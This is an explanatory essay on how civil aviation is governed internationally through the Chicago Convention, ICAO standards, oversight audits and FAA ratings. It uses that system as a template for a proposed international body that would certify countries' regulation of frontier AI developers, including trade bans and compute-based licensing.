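# Aviation certification, ICAO and incident reporting as templates for international AI oversight

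## How civil aviation is governed, and which parts AI proposals borrow

Each national government regulates its own country's civil airlines, aircraft and airspace, under technical rules that governments agree on through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO is a United Nations agency with 193 member countries. Since 2023, a number of researchers, companies and governments have proposed copying parts of this system for artificial intelligence, especially for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The rules would apply mainly to developers, the companies and other organisations that train these models and decide whether to release them.

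The legal basis of the aviation system is the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention. Under its first article, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. An international body therefore has only the powers over aviation that states give it, and in 1944 states disagreed sharply about how much power to give.

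### The bargain of 1944

Delegations from more than fifty countries met in Chicago from 1 November to 7 December 1944. According to ICAO's account, governments had brought four plans. Australia and New Zealand wanted an international body to own and run air services on the world's trunk routes, but the responsible committee rejected this early on. Britain wanted an international authority with wide discretion to allocate routes, fix fares and decide how often airlines could fly. Canada proposed similar powers but tied them to set formulae. The United States would accept an authority only for technical and consultative matters. For commercial services, it favoured what FLYING's *Commercial Aviation Turns 80* describes as "open skies", in which any airline could enter any market.

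The American and British positions followed each country's commercial interests. American factories had spent the war building transport aircraft while British ones built fighters and bombers, so an open market would have favoured American airlines as soon as the war ended. Before the conference, Adolf Berle, who led the American delegation, told foreign officials that American airlines had carried 80% of the world's external air commerce before the war, and that Congress would dislike any arrangement that cut into traffic it thought rightly belonged to those airlines, according to an Australian diplomatic record (McVey, *209 McVey to Bruce*). *POST-WAR AVIATION*, a press report from the opening of the conference, gives a blunter version of the argument, that the United States saw no reason to divide up post-war traffic for the benefit of countries that had lagged behind.

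From 12 to 20 November the American, British and Canadian delegations met almost continuously in private. They produced a partial draft that gave the new body no power to allocate routes and very little over fares, and that left open how many flights each airline could run. The draft then failed over a narrower disagreement about airlines' rights, which negotiators had sorted into five "freedoms of the air". The first two are rights of passage, to fly across a country and to land there for fuel or repairs. The other three, as the American Historical Association explains, are commercial privileges: carrying traffic out from the airline's home country, carrying it back, and picking up passengers at a stop along the way to take them on to another country. The last of these, the fifth freedom, would let an American airline flying from New York to Cairo by way of London sell seats from London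 to Cairo in competition with British carriers. The American and British governments both thought this right needed some limit, but they could not agree on the formula.

So the delegates left the disputed economic articles out of the Convention and put the freedoms into two separate, optional agreements. By the middle of 1947, 36 states had accepted the agreement on the two rights of passage. The agreement on all five freedoms never had more than 17 parties, and the United States withdrew from it that July. For everything else, the conference recommended a standard form of bilateral treaty. Britain and the United States settled their dispute with a bilateral treaty in Bermuda in 1946. TIME's *The Air Clears* reported that the Americans accepted minimum fares on the North Atlantic, fixed by a conference of airlines and reviewed by both governments, while the British stopped trying to limit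 the number of American flights and dropped their opposition to the fifth freedom. Bilateral agreements still govern routes, frequencies and sometimes capacity and fares. They are necessary because, under Article 6 of the Convention, no airline may run a scheduled international service into a country without that country's permission.

The technical committees had a much easier time. Washington's letter of invitation (ICAO's *Chicago Conference Invitation*) had already noted broad agreement on the need for uniform operating and safety standards, although it was an imperfect guide, since it also noted broad agreement on the control of fares. In five weeks the committees drafted some 188 pages of recommendations on airworthiness, air traffic control and similar matters. Common standards such as runway markings helped every airline that flew abroad and took passengers from none. Because the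 delegates could agree on safety rules but not on market access, safety rules became multilateral and market access was left to pairs of governments.

### What ICAO can and cannot do

ICAO's main power is to write rules. Article 37 directs it to adopt "international standards and recommended practices" on many subjects, including airworthiness, crew licensing, air traffic control, aerodromes and accident investigation. ICAO's Council, a body of 36 states, adopts these Standards and Recommended Practices, which appear in annexes to the Convention. SKYbrary's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)* explains that the full Assembly of members elects the Council every three years, with places for the states of chief importance in air transport, those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and regions that would otherwise have no seat.

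The procedure makes it easy for a rule to take effect. Two-thirds of the Council must vote for a new annex, which the Council then sends to every member state. The annex takes effect within three months, or after a longer period that the Council sets, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval before then. No parliament has to ratify it, and a state that does nothing has in practice consented.

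A single state can opt out almost as easily. Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable or thinks a different rule necessary must notify ICAO of the difference, and the Council must inform all the other states. After an amendment, the state has sixty days to give notice. This duty applies to standards, and Article 38 does not mention recommended practices. Over the high seas, the rules of flight made under the Convention apply directly, and no state can substitute its own. The Convention does not cover "state aircraft", which Article 3 defines as those in military, customs and police service.

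ICAO does not license airlines, certify aircraft or test pilots. It describes itself as "not an international aviation regulator" in *ICAO*, its profile on the recruitment site Impactpool. It cannot close a country's airspace, shut down a route or condemn an airline for a poor safety record. ICAO says state authorities have the sovereign responsibility to interpret and implement its standards, and it refers questions about a country's compliance to that country's own regulator.

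The Convention contains penalties, but other states have to initiate and enforce them. The Council must report infractions to the members. If two states disagree about what the Convention requires and negotiation fails, either may ask the Council for a decision, which can be appealed. If an airline then fails to comply with a final decision, every member state has agreed to bar it from its airspace, and the Assembly must suspend the vote of a state in default. This process begins with a dispute between governments, and nothing in these articles allows ICAO to act against an airline or a manufacturer on its own initiative.

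### Which state answers for an aircraft

ICAO does not certify anything, so national authorities must, and a single flight may involve several of them. For example, a company in Brazil might design a jet that a leasing firm registers in Ireland and an airline in Kenya flies to Cairo.

Brazil is the State of Design, meaning it has jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for the design. Its aviation authority issues the type certificate, which approves the design itself. According to Sofema Online's *ICAO Annex 8 State Responsibilities Related to Design & Production*, the State of Design must also keep sending safety information about the type, including mandatory corrective instructions, for as long as the aircraft remain in use.

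Ireland is the State of Registry. An aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it, and under Article 31 that state issues or validates a certificate of airworthiness for the individual aircraft. It must also issue or validate the crew's licences, so Kenyan pilots flying this jet need Ireland to accept their Kenyan licences unless the two governments have arranged otherwise.

Kenya is the State of the Operator. It grants the airline its air operator certificate and has the last word on the safety of its flight operations, which covers such things as training, supervision and maintenance arrangements. (ICAO's guidance also recognises a State of Manufacture, for cases where one country designs an aircraft and another builds it; the third edition of ICAO's airworthiness manual sorts its material by these four roles.)

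Responsibility for an aircraft's safety is easy to trace when one country fills all the regulatory roles, but leasing has made that less common. ICAO (2005), a study of how economic liberalisation affects safety, found that airlines were increasingly using foreign-registered aircraft, some of which rarely or never returned to the country whose inspectors were responsible for their airworthiness. Some owners chose a register for tax reasons. Others chose one for its minimal oversight, a practice known in shipping as using a flag of convenience, and the study regarded these cases as the serious safety problem. Article 83 bis, added to the Chicago Convention by amendment, lets a State of Registry transfer its duties to the State of the Operator by agreement. Ireland could, for example, hand Kenya the oversight of an Irish-registered jet flown by a Kenyan airline. Such transfers are voluntary,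 and by March 2005 only 34 states had made any. States may also entrust the work to a regional agency, as European countries do for much of theirs, but according to the study each state remains legally responsible.

### Why each state depends on the others' regulators

When the jet lands in Cairo, Egyptian officials have not examined its design, maintenance or pilots. Article 33 still requires them, like every other member state, to accept the airworthiness certificate and crew licences issued by the State of Registry, provided that the requirements behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set by ICAO. Without a rule like this, each country would have to inspect every foreign aircraft and examine every foreign pilot itself, or turn them away.

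This system makes Egypt's safety depend partly on the work of inspectors in Ireland, Kenya and Brazil. ICAO's study described it as "based on mutual trust and recognition". The proviso in Article 33 protects countries only partly, because it covers the requirements under which a regulator issued a certificate but not how well the regulator applied them. A country can copy ICAO's standards into its law word for word, employ almost nobody to enforce them, and still issue certificates that look like any other country's.

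Article 16 allows the authorities of any member state to search a foreign aircraft when it lands or departs and to inspect its papers. These checks do not close the gap because, as the study pointed out, a valid certificate of airworthiness does not necessarily mean that the aircraft is airworthy on the day.

Recognition also explains why states mostly keep to international standards, even though Article 38 lets them depart from almost any of them by writing to ICAO. Other countries don't have to recognize certificates that rest on requirements below the minimum. If an aircraft failed to meet an international airworthiness standard at certification, its papers must list every shortfall, and it may fly abroad only with the permission of each state it enters. A government whose airlines want to fly abroad therefore has a strong reason to meet the minimum standards, whether or not ICAO can punish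 it.

Article 33 covers only the individual aircraft and its crew. A country that wants to put a foreign design on its own register must still decide whether to accept the type certificate of the State of Design. The bilateral treaties still govern the right to carry passengers.

### What AI proposals borrow

On 17 September 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said that AI may eventually need a safety regime similar to the one for civil aviation. People who make this comparison do not always mean the same part of aviation. The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* collected reactions to her remark. Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law at the National University of Singapore, expected that the United States and China would have to lead, and that a treaty and an agency like ICAO could in time bring in other countries.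 Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, an American non-profit, pointed instead to investigations that look for causes rather than assign blame, and to rigorous testing before anyone deploys a high-risk system.

Most of what AI proposals take from aviation falls into three separate practices. The first is ICAO's audits of countries' safety oversight, which address a problem created by Article 33: governments must rely on foreign regulators whose work they cannot see. The second is the approval of designs before use, which exists because passengers cannot judge an aircraft themselves and a design flaw recurs in every aircraft of that type. The third is no-blame reporting together with independent investigation. This is useful because the people who know most about a mistake are often the ones who made it, and they will keep quiet if they would lose their licence for speaking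 up.

ICAO itself does only the auditing, which it developed decades after the 1944 Convention and which no article of the Convention covers. National authorities approve designs, and the Convention largely assumes that they do. Article 26 requires the state where a serious accident happens to hold an inquiry and let the State of Registry send observers, but it doesn't mention blame. Aviation developed protection from blame later, and that protection does not cover gross negligence or crime. In AI, an audit would apply to a government, an approval to a particular frontier model, and a reporting system to developers and the people who work for them.

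## How countries' aviation regulators are audited

Article 33 obliges Egypt to accept an Irish airworthiness certificate, but it gives Egypt no way to check whether Irish inspectors do their jobs. ICAO tries to provide that information through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), the first of the three practices that AI proposals borrow. USOAP auditors examine a country's aviation laws and the authority that applies them, not its airlines.

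ICAO began the audits in 1999. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, traces them to a rise in accidents in the late 1980s and 1990s that looked likely to worsen as traffic grew. The early audits covered personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO added accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes, and began a six-year cycle of audits. Since 2013 it has instead chosen which countries to visit each year based on their earlier results, how much flying they do and their progress on known problems. ICAO calls this approach continuous monitoring. Most countries are not audited in most years.

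### What the auditors ask

Under Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, a state's safety oversight has eight "critical elements". A state needs five of them before it can oversee anyone: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with money and clear functions, qualified technical staff, and guidance and equipment for those staff. The law must give inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records. For the other three, the authority must check that people and companies meet the requirements before it licenses or certifies them, keep inspecting them afterwards, and get safety problems resolved, by enforcement if necessary.

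Auditors test these elements with a standard list of "protocol questions". The edition that ICAO used from 2022 to 2024 had 790. Each question belongs to one critical element and one of eight audit areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. The state must show that it complies. If the auditors cannot get enough evidence, they issue a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". Some questions, such as those about aircraft design, don't apply to every country.

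The answers produce a percentage that ICAO calls effective implementation:

effective implementation = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

A country's overall score can hide weak oversight, as an invented example shows. Of the 790 questions, 140 do not apply to the country, which leaves 650. The auditors mark 442 of these satisfactory, so the country scores 68% overall. But 200 of the 650 questions concern certification, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems, and the auditors mark only 100 of those satisfactory. The country therefore scores 50% on the work of oversight and 76% (342 out of 450) on the laws, staff and guidance behind it.

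The formula also gives every question the same weight, so a gap in training records can lower a country's score as much as a gap in inspections. ICAO has partly dealt with both problems by adding two narrower scores to its online country profiles. One covers only certification, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems. The other covers "priority" questions, which ICAO believes significantly affect operational safety.

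### Closing a finding, and the red flag

To close a finding, a state must correct every deficiency in it and send ICAO the evidence. If the problem was a missing regulation or written procedure, ICAO's experts can check the documents remotely. Otherwise, a team may have to visit. The state's score rises only after ICAO has verified the correction. If the invented country closed 13 of its findings, its score would rise from 68% to 70%.

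Audit results became public gradually. By mid-2008, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2008), all member states had agreed to post their results, but each could choose between the full report and a one-page chart. Authorised officials of other states could read an unabridged confidential version. Anyone can now compare countries' scores in each area using ICAO's online viewer, *USOAP Results*.

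ICAO issues a separate warning, called a Significant Safety Concern, for an urgent deficiency that poses an immediate risk to safety. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* records one new case that year. According to a note in the ICAO viewer, the warning means that the state's oversight is too weak to ensure that airlines, aircraft and airports follow ICAO's standards, not necessarily that any of them is deficient. ICAO sends its detailed findings to every member state and leaves each to decide what to do about them.

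### Who acts on a bad result

ICAO cannot fine a country or ground its airlines, so a country faces consequences for poor oversight only when other governments respond to it. The United States responds most systematically. Its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), makes its own assessments of countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to fly there, or "codeshare" with American airlines. In a codeshare, one airline sells seats on another's flight under its own flight code. Under its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the FAA, like ICAO, judges the country rather than the airline and uses the same eight critical elements.

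The FAA then rates the country Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards for safety oversight, or Category 2 if it does not. When it revised Pakistan's rating, the FAA explained that airlines from a Category 1 country may start services to the United States and carry US airlines' codes, while those from a Category 2 country may not start new services. According to *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*, a reference article on the programme, Category 2 airlines can keep their existing US flights and codeshares but cannot expand them beyond their level on the date of the assessment.

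The rating does not apply to a foreign airline's domestic flights or to its flights between its home country and a third country, according to the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022), so a government whose airlines have no interest in the American market loses little from a bad rating. However, the FAA can rate countries that ICAO has not audited. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), a list of ratings from April of that year, puts Bangladesh and six eastern Caribbean states in Category 2. One of the six is Dominica, which ICAO had never audited by the end of 2024.

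In May 2019 the FAA moved Costa Rica from Category 1 to Category 2. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the rating meant either that the country lacked the laws needed to oversee airlines to international minimum standards, or that its aviation authority fell short in areas such as technical expertise, trained staff, record-keeping or inspection procedures. Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any. According to Air Freight News, the FAA reassessed the authority in 2020, met its officials in January 2021 and then restored Category 1. Costa Rica had spent at least twenty months in Category 2. Much of that time fell during the pandemic, when few airlines anywhere were adding routes, so the freeze probably affected its airlines less than it would have in other years.

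Costa Rican airlines could regain the right to new routes only if their government fixed the regulator, however much they improved their own safety records. The American system therefore gives airlines a commercial reason to want a competent regulator at home, which they might otherwise see mainly as an expense and a nuisance.

The European Union can go further with its Air Safety List. The European Commission can list a single airline or every airline that a particular country oversees. Depending on the entry, a listed airline is either banned from flying to the EU or allowed to fly there only under restrictions. A full ban ends existing flights, which a Category 2 rating allows to continue.

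### What the scores show

The global average reached 69% in 2025, as ICAO announced in July 2026. States do worst at resolving safety problems they have already identified, at keeping enough qualified technical staff, and at surveillance. The averages for ICAO's seven regions at the end of 2024, from ICAO, differ much more in the work of oversight than in the laws behind it:

| Region | Aviation law | Surveillance | Resolving safety problems |
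|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5% | 76.8% | 70.5% |
| Middle East | 83.7% | 68.0% | 60.9% |
| Western and Central Africa | 82.6% | 48.5% | 35.7% |
| South America | 78.3% | 62.1% | 63.9% |
| North America, Central America and Caribbean | 74.5% | 58.1% | 56.6% |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 73.5% | 46.4% | 37.6% |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0% | 62.5% | 57.1% |

Western and Central Africa scores within two points of Europe on aviation law, but about half as high as Europe on resolving safety problems. Article 33 leaves this gap between law and practice open, and an audit of statutes alone would not have revealed it.

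Between 2014 and 2024 the global average score rose from 62.5% to 68.7%. Scores for laws, regulations, institutions, staff and guidance rose by 9.6 points on average, but the score for resolving safety problems rose by only two, from 55.1% to 57.1%. Even after passing a law, a state has to pay inspectors every year. ICAO found that 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff, who can often earn more in industry or even elsewhere in government. About 35% have no effective way to fund their safety authorities adequately.

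The audits also check two of the ways states are supposed to keep each other informed. Over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying and notifying their differences from ICAO's standards, as Article 38 requires. The rest do not, so other governments cannot assume that a state meets every standard because it has notified no differences. Most states that have ratified Article 83 bis, which covers transferring the oversight of aircraft between states, have not fully adapted their laws or agreements, so it is unclear which state must oversee the aircraft.

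### Whether the audits make flying safer

ICAO's case that its audits reduce accidents rests largely on a chart of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. The chart compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number there would have been if the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999 had persisted while traffic grew. The actual number falls well below this projection after the audits begin.

The comparison is weak evidence that the audits reduced accidents. It assumes that without them the accident rate would never have fallen below its lowest annual level before 2000, even though aircraft, navigation equipment and training were all changing at the same time. ICAO also credits better technology and other measures alongside the programme. There is no useful control group, because ICAO has audited nearly every state, and the few it has not audited include Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen,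 which differ from other countries in many ways besides aviation oversight.

Comparing countries' scores with their accident rates would be a better test, but national income would confound it. A rich country can afford more inspectors as well as newer aircraft, better airports and better radar. Its wealth might therefore explain both its high score and its low accident rate, and improving the score alone might do little to reduce accidents. A convincing study would have to compare countries with similar incomes and fleets, or follow the same countries as their oversight changed.

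It would also have too few accidents to study. According to ICAO, airlines flew 38 million scheduled flights on larger aeroplanes in 2025 and had four fatal accidents, down from ten the year before. Most countries have none in a typical year, so a single crash can greatly change a small country's record. One accident can also change the world total. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 even though there were fewer fatal accidents, because one of them killed 260 people. Researchers could also count non-fatal accidents, but there were 81 of these in 2025, which is still few across 193 countries.

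The evidence on the narrower question of whether auditing improves oversight is better, but mixed. ICAO compared successive audits of the same states between 2014 and 2024. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39 (about 44%), by an average of 15.3 points. ICAO interprets the overall gain of 4.9 points as a sign of the programme's positive effect. But some regulators evidently deteriorate after an audit, so a state's old score can be a poor guide to its present condition.

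### Slow audits and uneven enforcement

Many states' audit scores are old. ICAO carried out 15 safety audits in 2025. At that rate, it would need about thirteen years to audit all 193 member states. By the end of 2024, 34 states had received no audit or other activity under continuous monitoring. Six had never had an audit (Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen), and ICAO had audited Afghanistan and Iraq only by reviewing documents. ICAO also postponed ten activities at states' request between 2022 and 2024.

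Funding is part of the problem. ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process*, apparently from the late 2010s, describes a programme that had unstable funding and relied heavily on consultants and staff lent by other organisations. Three of the eight audit areas had no dedicated standards officer. ICAO has since been reforming the programme, but the number of audits in 2025 suggests that it is still short of capacity.

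Enforcement of even the most basic rules also varies. Article 12 of the Convention requires each state to make sure that aircraft in its territory, and its own aircraft anywhere, obey the Rules of the Air, and to prosecute violators. In October 2026 ICAO reported that enforcement was "inconsistent, and coordination is often lacking", according to CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'*. Its Legal Committee proposed guidance on Article 12, the first in the 82 years since the Chicago conference, and a platform on which governments could notify each other of suspected violations and find the official responsible. The committee also wanted to let states use administrative penalties, civil actions or education instead of criminal prosecution. The proposals still have to go to the Council. They would make it easier for states to enforce the rules but would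 not give ICAO the power to enforce them.

Accident investigation has the lowest average score of the eight audit areas, at 56%. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, found that investigators completed only 63% of reports on time for 2019 to 2023. UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities* gives regional figures ranging from 19% in Africa to 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

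### When a large state refuses

On 15 June 2022 ICAO notified its members of a Significant Safety Concern about "dual registration" in Russia. After Western sanctions, Russia had put leased foreign aircraft on its own register while they were still on other countries' registers. The Convention forbids this practice, which creates a risk that each State of Registry will leave an aircraft's airworthiness to the other. Russia had 90 days to resolve the concern before ICAO made it public. It did not satisfy ICAO, which published the red flag that September.

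Russia was still contesting the flag three years later. In *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025), a paper for ICAO's Assembly, Russia calls the decision political and objects that ICAO made it without an on-site audit. It also points out that its score of 80.69% from its last full audit, in 2014 and 2015, still stood. Russia's score for airworthiness, the area the flag concerned, was 77.4% in 2022, above ICAO's 75% target for states.

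That argument shows the limits of the score more than it refutes the concern, because auditors who visited in 2015 could not have assessed what Russia did with leased aircraft in 2022. Russia's complaint about procedure still has some merit. When ICAO raises an urgent concern about a state at odds with many of its members, that state would have less reason to dismiss the finding if it came from an on-site audit.

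The pressure that worked on Costa Rica also has little effect here. Costa Rica could regain the chance to add American routes by fixing its regulator. Russia's paper lists closed airspace, detained aircraft and withdrawn airworthiness certificates among the restrictions already imposed on some states. Better oversight alone would not lift restrictions that governments had imposed for other reasons.

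The Convention's procedure for disputes between states has produced little more. In 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which was shot down over Ukraine in July 2014. In May 2025 the Council decided that Russia had breached Article 3 bis, which protects civil aircraft in flight from attack. According to ICAO's *Supplement to the 2024 Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly*, the remedy was for the parties to immediately negotiate reparation in good faith. An appeal can delay even a preliminary ruling. When the Council rejected Iran's initial objection to a case brought by Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice. Under the Convention, that appeal suspended the Council's decision until the court rules.

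ICAO has also failed to stop interference with the satellite signals that aircraft use to navigate. Asian Aviation's *ICAO Assembly News in Brief* reported that the Assembly deplored interference from North Korea and Russia, which had continued after the Council repeatedly raised the matter.

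## The proposal to certify countries, not companies, for AI

An audit can push a country to fix its aviation regulator because other governments may restrict its airlines if it doesn't. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar arrangement for AI. States would set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to audit how each country regulates its AI developers and to certify the countries that met an agreed standard. Certified countries would then refuse goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips needed to train models.

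The twelve authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft, started from the problem that one country's rules cannot protect it from another country's AI. Anyone with an internet connection can use a model offered online from another continent, and a thief can copy a model exactly, like any other digital file. Governments may also relax their rules to give their own developers an advantage, which pressures other governments to do the same.

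### Why governments would hold the certificate

Under the proposal, only the home regulator sees inside a leading AI developer, and the IAIO examines the regulator. An international body could instead inspect developers directly, as certifiers of sustainable timber inspect forestry firms, but the proposal rejects this for the leading developers, mainly because of secrecy. To test a frontier model properly, an inspector may need to see its internal workings and how the developer trained it. An international inspectorate with that access to every leading developer would hold the trade secrets of competing companies and rival states, and its staff could leak them.

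A home regulator can also act faster, because it has legal power over the developer and doesn't have to refer a violation to an international council. Governments could still choose how to meet the standards. For example, the European Union could keep stricter privacy rules than the United States while both met the same minimum standards on threats to public safety.

The secrecy problem also affects how the IAIO writes its standards. Suppose a developer finds a training method that is ten times as efficient. A rule for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation would then miss equally capable models that used a tenth as much, until somebody told the IAIO to lower the threshold. But telling the IAIO could alert competitors to the method.

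Trager and colleagues looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, for ways to use sensitive information without leaking it. After the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq in the 1990s, the agency began using intelligence from member states, restricted it to a few staff and punished leaks. Under their proposal, a government could also recommend a standard to the IAIO without explaining why. They expected these methods to help but not to solve the problem.

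### What a country would need

The IAIO would write its standards together with national regulators, developers and academics. In the version that the authors sketch, every certified country must run three kinds of licensing:

- A developer needs a licence to train and release any model that takes more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 arithmetic operations. It must describe the data, hardware and training method to the regulator in advance, and either the developer or an outside party must evaluate the risks.
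- A company that trains such models needs a licence of its own, which depends on its security, its record of compliance and how it shares its models.
- A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips needs a licence too. Its operator must account for the chips it buys, turn away unlicensed developers and report any customer who trains a frontier model.

The example thresholds leave a gap. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 chips perform 4 × 10^17, and

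10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

A centre with 999 chips would need no licence, yet in about a month it could train a model that would need one. A developer could also split one training run among several small centres. To address splitting, the proposal suggests that regulators consider how close together the chips are and how fast their connections are. The numbers are only examples, and under the proposal regulators would revise the computation threshold as algorithms improved.

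The IAIO would certify a country only if it judged that the country had the right laws and could reliably enforce them. A small country might struggle to hire people who can do this, so it could ask the IAIO to monitor its developers. Its own government would still have to impose any penalties.

Trager and colleagues left open whether the organisation should be a UN agency like ICAO. The great powers share an interest in safe flying but have less in common on AI, where one government might use the monitoring to learn about another's developers. They therefore also considered an independent non-profit organisation and a partnership between governments and private bodies. For the board, they pointed to the IAEA, which guarantees ten seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology at the time.

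### What the design takes from other bodies

The proposal follows ICAO in dividing labour between an international auditor and the governments that act on its findings. According to the proposal, the FAA can prohibit a deficient country's airlines from operating in the United States. However, a Category 2 rating lets existing flights continue. A complete ban on AI products would more closely resemble a full ban under the European Union's Air Safety List.

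The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, also audits its member states. If a country falls badly short, foreign ports can detain its ships or turn them away. Ships from compliant countries may also face costly inspections after dealing with the ports of a non-compliant one, which discourages contact with that country. The IAIO scheme similarly penalises a manufacturer in a certified country for using a model from an uncertified one.

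The third model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It checks whether a country has the right laws and, using eleven defined outcomes, whether its system works in practice. The IAIO would probably check both too. FATF also publishes lists of deficient countries, and it operates without a treaty.

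The scheme leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the full report, Trager, Kreps and Harack say they expect such systems to need a different regulatory approach. The full report adds that private companies do most of the leading research, that arms control is slow and often fails, and that experience with civilian rules could help with later military ones.

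The Chicago Convention's exception for military aircraft is easier to apply than one for military AI, because an aircraft on a given flight is either in military service or not, whereas a company can sell the same model to a hospital and an army. A government that wanted to shield a project from the IAIO could also take direct control of it and call it military.

### The two trade levers

The proposal would use import and export bans to put pressure on uncertified countries. Each certified country would allow the sale of AI products only if every country in the products' AI supply chain had a certificate. It would also ban exports of AI chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. Governments already run similar export controls for missile technology and for materials used in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Members of those arrangements share information about sales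 and agree not to undercut each other, so that a buyer refused by one member can't just buy from another.

Sanctions often fail because each government wants others to bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggested making both bans a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with an uncertified neighbour would then risk losing its own certificate, and governments could avoid enforcement only by agreeing to change the international rules. They acknowledged that this makes the agreement harder to start. It also makes the agreement fragile, because if one or a few large markets left, others could drop the condition or leave too.

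The proposal is less specific about how a country would lose its certificate. A country keeps it by complying fully, but the proposal sets no period for correcting a fault and no procedure for appeal. ICAO gave Russia 90 days to deal with a safety concern before publishing it, and FATF has a separate list for countries that have agreed to fix their problems. An IAIO would need a similar intermediate step, because governments would hesitate to stop all AI trade with a country whose regulator had fallen behind on its paperwork.

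### How one country would go through the scheme

Imagine a country called Morland. A developer there with about 300 employees has trained a model above the threshold in a local data centre with 4,000 chips. The developer sells a claims-handling service to insurers abroad. A Morland company that makes hearing aids uses the same model to write the software inside them, and exports most of what it makes.

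Morland's parliament has copied the IAIO's standards into law. The auditors find that the new regulator has six employees, none of whom can check whether the developer trained its model on the hardware it declared, and that the data centre has never reported a customer. The IAIO judges the laws adequate but refuses a certificate because the regulator cannot enforce them.

The foreign insurers cancel their contracts because their governments now forbid them to use the Morland service. The hearing-aid company can rewrite its software with a model from a certified country. The IAIO's members may still refuse its products if that model runs in an uncertified data centre or if the company cannot document the change. The data centre needs to replace ageing chips, but its foreign supplier can no longer get an export licence.

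The developer and the manufacturer press the government to fix the regulator. Hiring and training enough specialists could take years, so Morland asks the IAIO to monitor the developer and the data centre. It also passes a law that lets its own courts fine them based on the IAIO's findings. After a second audit, Morland gets its certificate. It must then impose the same import and export bans on other uncertified countries, including a neighbour that used to buy its insurance software.

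Morland gives in because it needs foreign customers and chips, and because other governments can tell which products involve its AI, but neither condition will always hold.

### Tracing AI through a supply chain

An aircraft has to land to do business, and an official can read its registration from the tail, but nobody can tell by inspecting a hearing aid which AI model helped write its software. Customs officers would have to rely on the manufacturer's documents, and the manufacturer might not know which models its suppliers had used.

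In chain-of-custody auditing, every company that handles a product keeps records of where it came from. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable timber, uses this method because certified and uncertified planks look the same. An auditor can compare how much certified timber a sawmill bought with how much it sold. This comparison doesn't work for AI models, because one copy of a model can help to design any number of products without being used up.

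Trager and colleagues recognised that software is harder to control than physical goods, and said that export-control systems would have to evolve. They pointed to ways to mark a digital file's owner and show whether anyone has tampered with it. They also argued that a regulator can find supply chains almost impossible to understand unless it can rely on regulators elsewhere. On this view, certification reduces tracing because an importer need not investigate what happened inside a certified country.

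Proposals for verification have focused on where models are trained. The 2023 report proposed that regulators be able to confirm that a developer had run a project on the hardware it declared, and recommended exploring an international register of AI chips, each with a unique identifier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and suggests that countries could eventually let international auditors run tests in their data centres. These methods could show what a cooperating country had trained, but they would not help a customs officer establish which model someone had used to write a piece of software.

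The import ban would work better on online services that large companies buy. An insurer, for example, has contracts, invoices and a compliance department, and would risk a fine if it used a forbidden supplier. A government could enforce the ban by requiring such firms to keep records, without having to inspect anything at the border. It would have much more trouble stopping an individual from using a free service from abroad.

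Open-weight models are harder still to control. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. People in certified countries could use an open-weight model from an uncertified country without buying or importing anything. If a developer in a certified country published a model's weights, people in uncertified countries could download it despite the export ban.

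Under the proposal, regulators would act before and during training, when they have far fewer companies to watch, because many more people can run an advanced model than can afford to train one. They would also control access to finished models, including the copying and export of their weights. To protect the export ban, they would have to forbid some open releases, which would be a substantial loss for researchers and small companies.

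*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may itself undermine safety. Under its own scheme, sustained non-compliance would lead to suspension of certification, which would limit use of the infrastructure the scheme governs. This sanction depends less on finding AI inside imported goods, but it would have little effect on someone running a downloaded model on a private machine.

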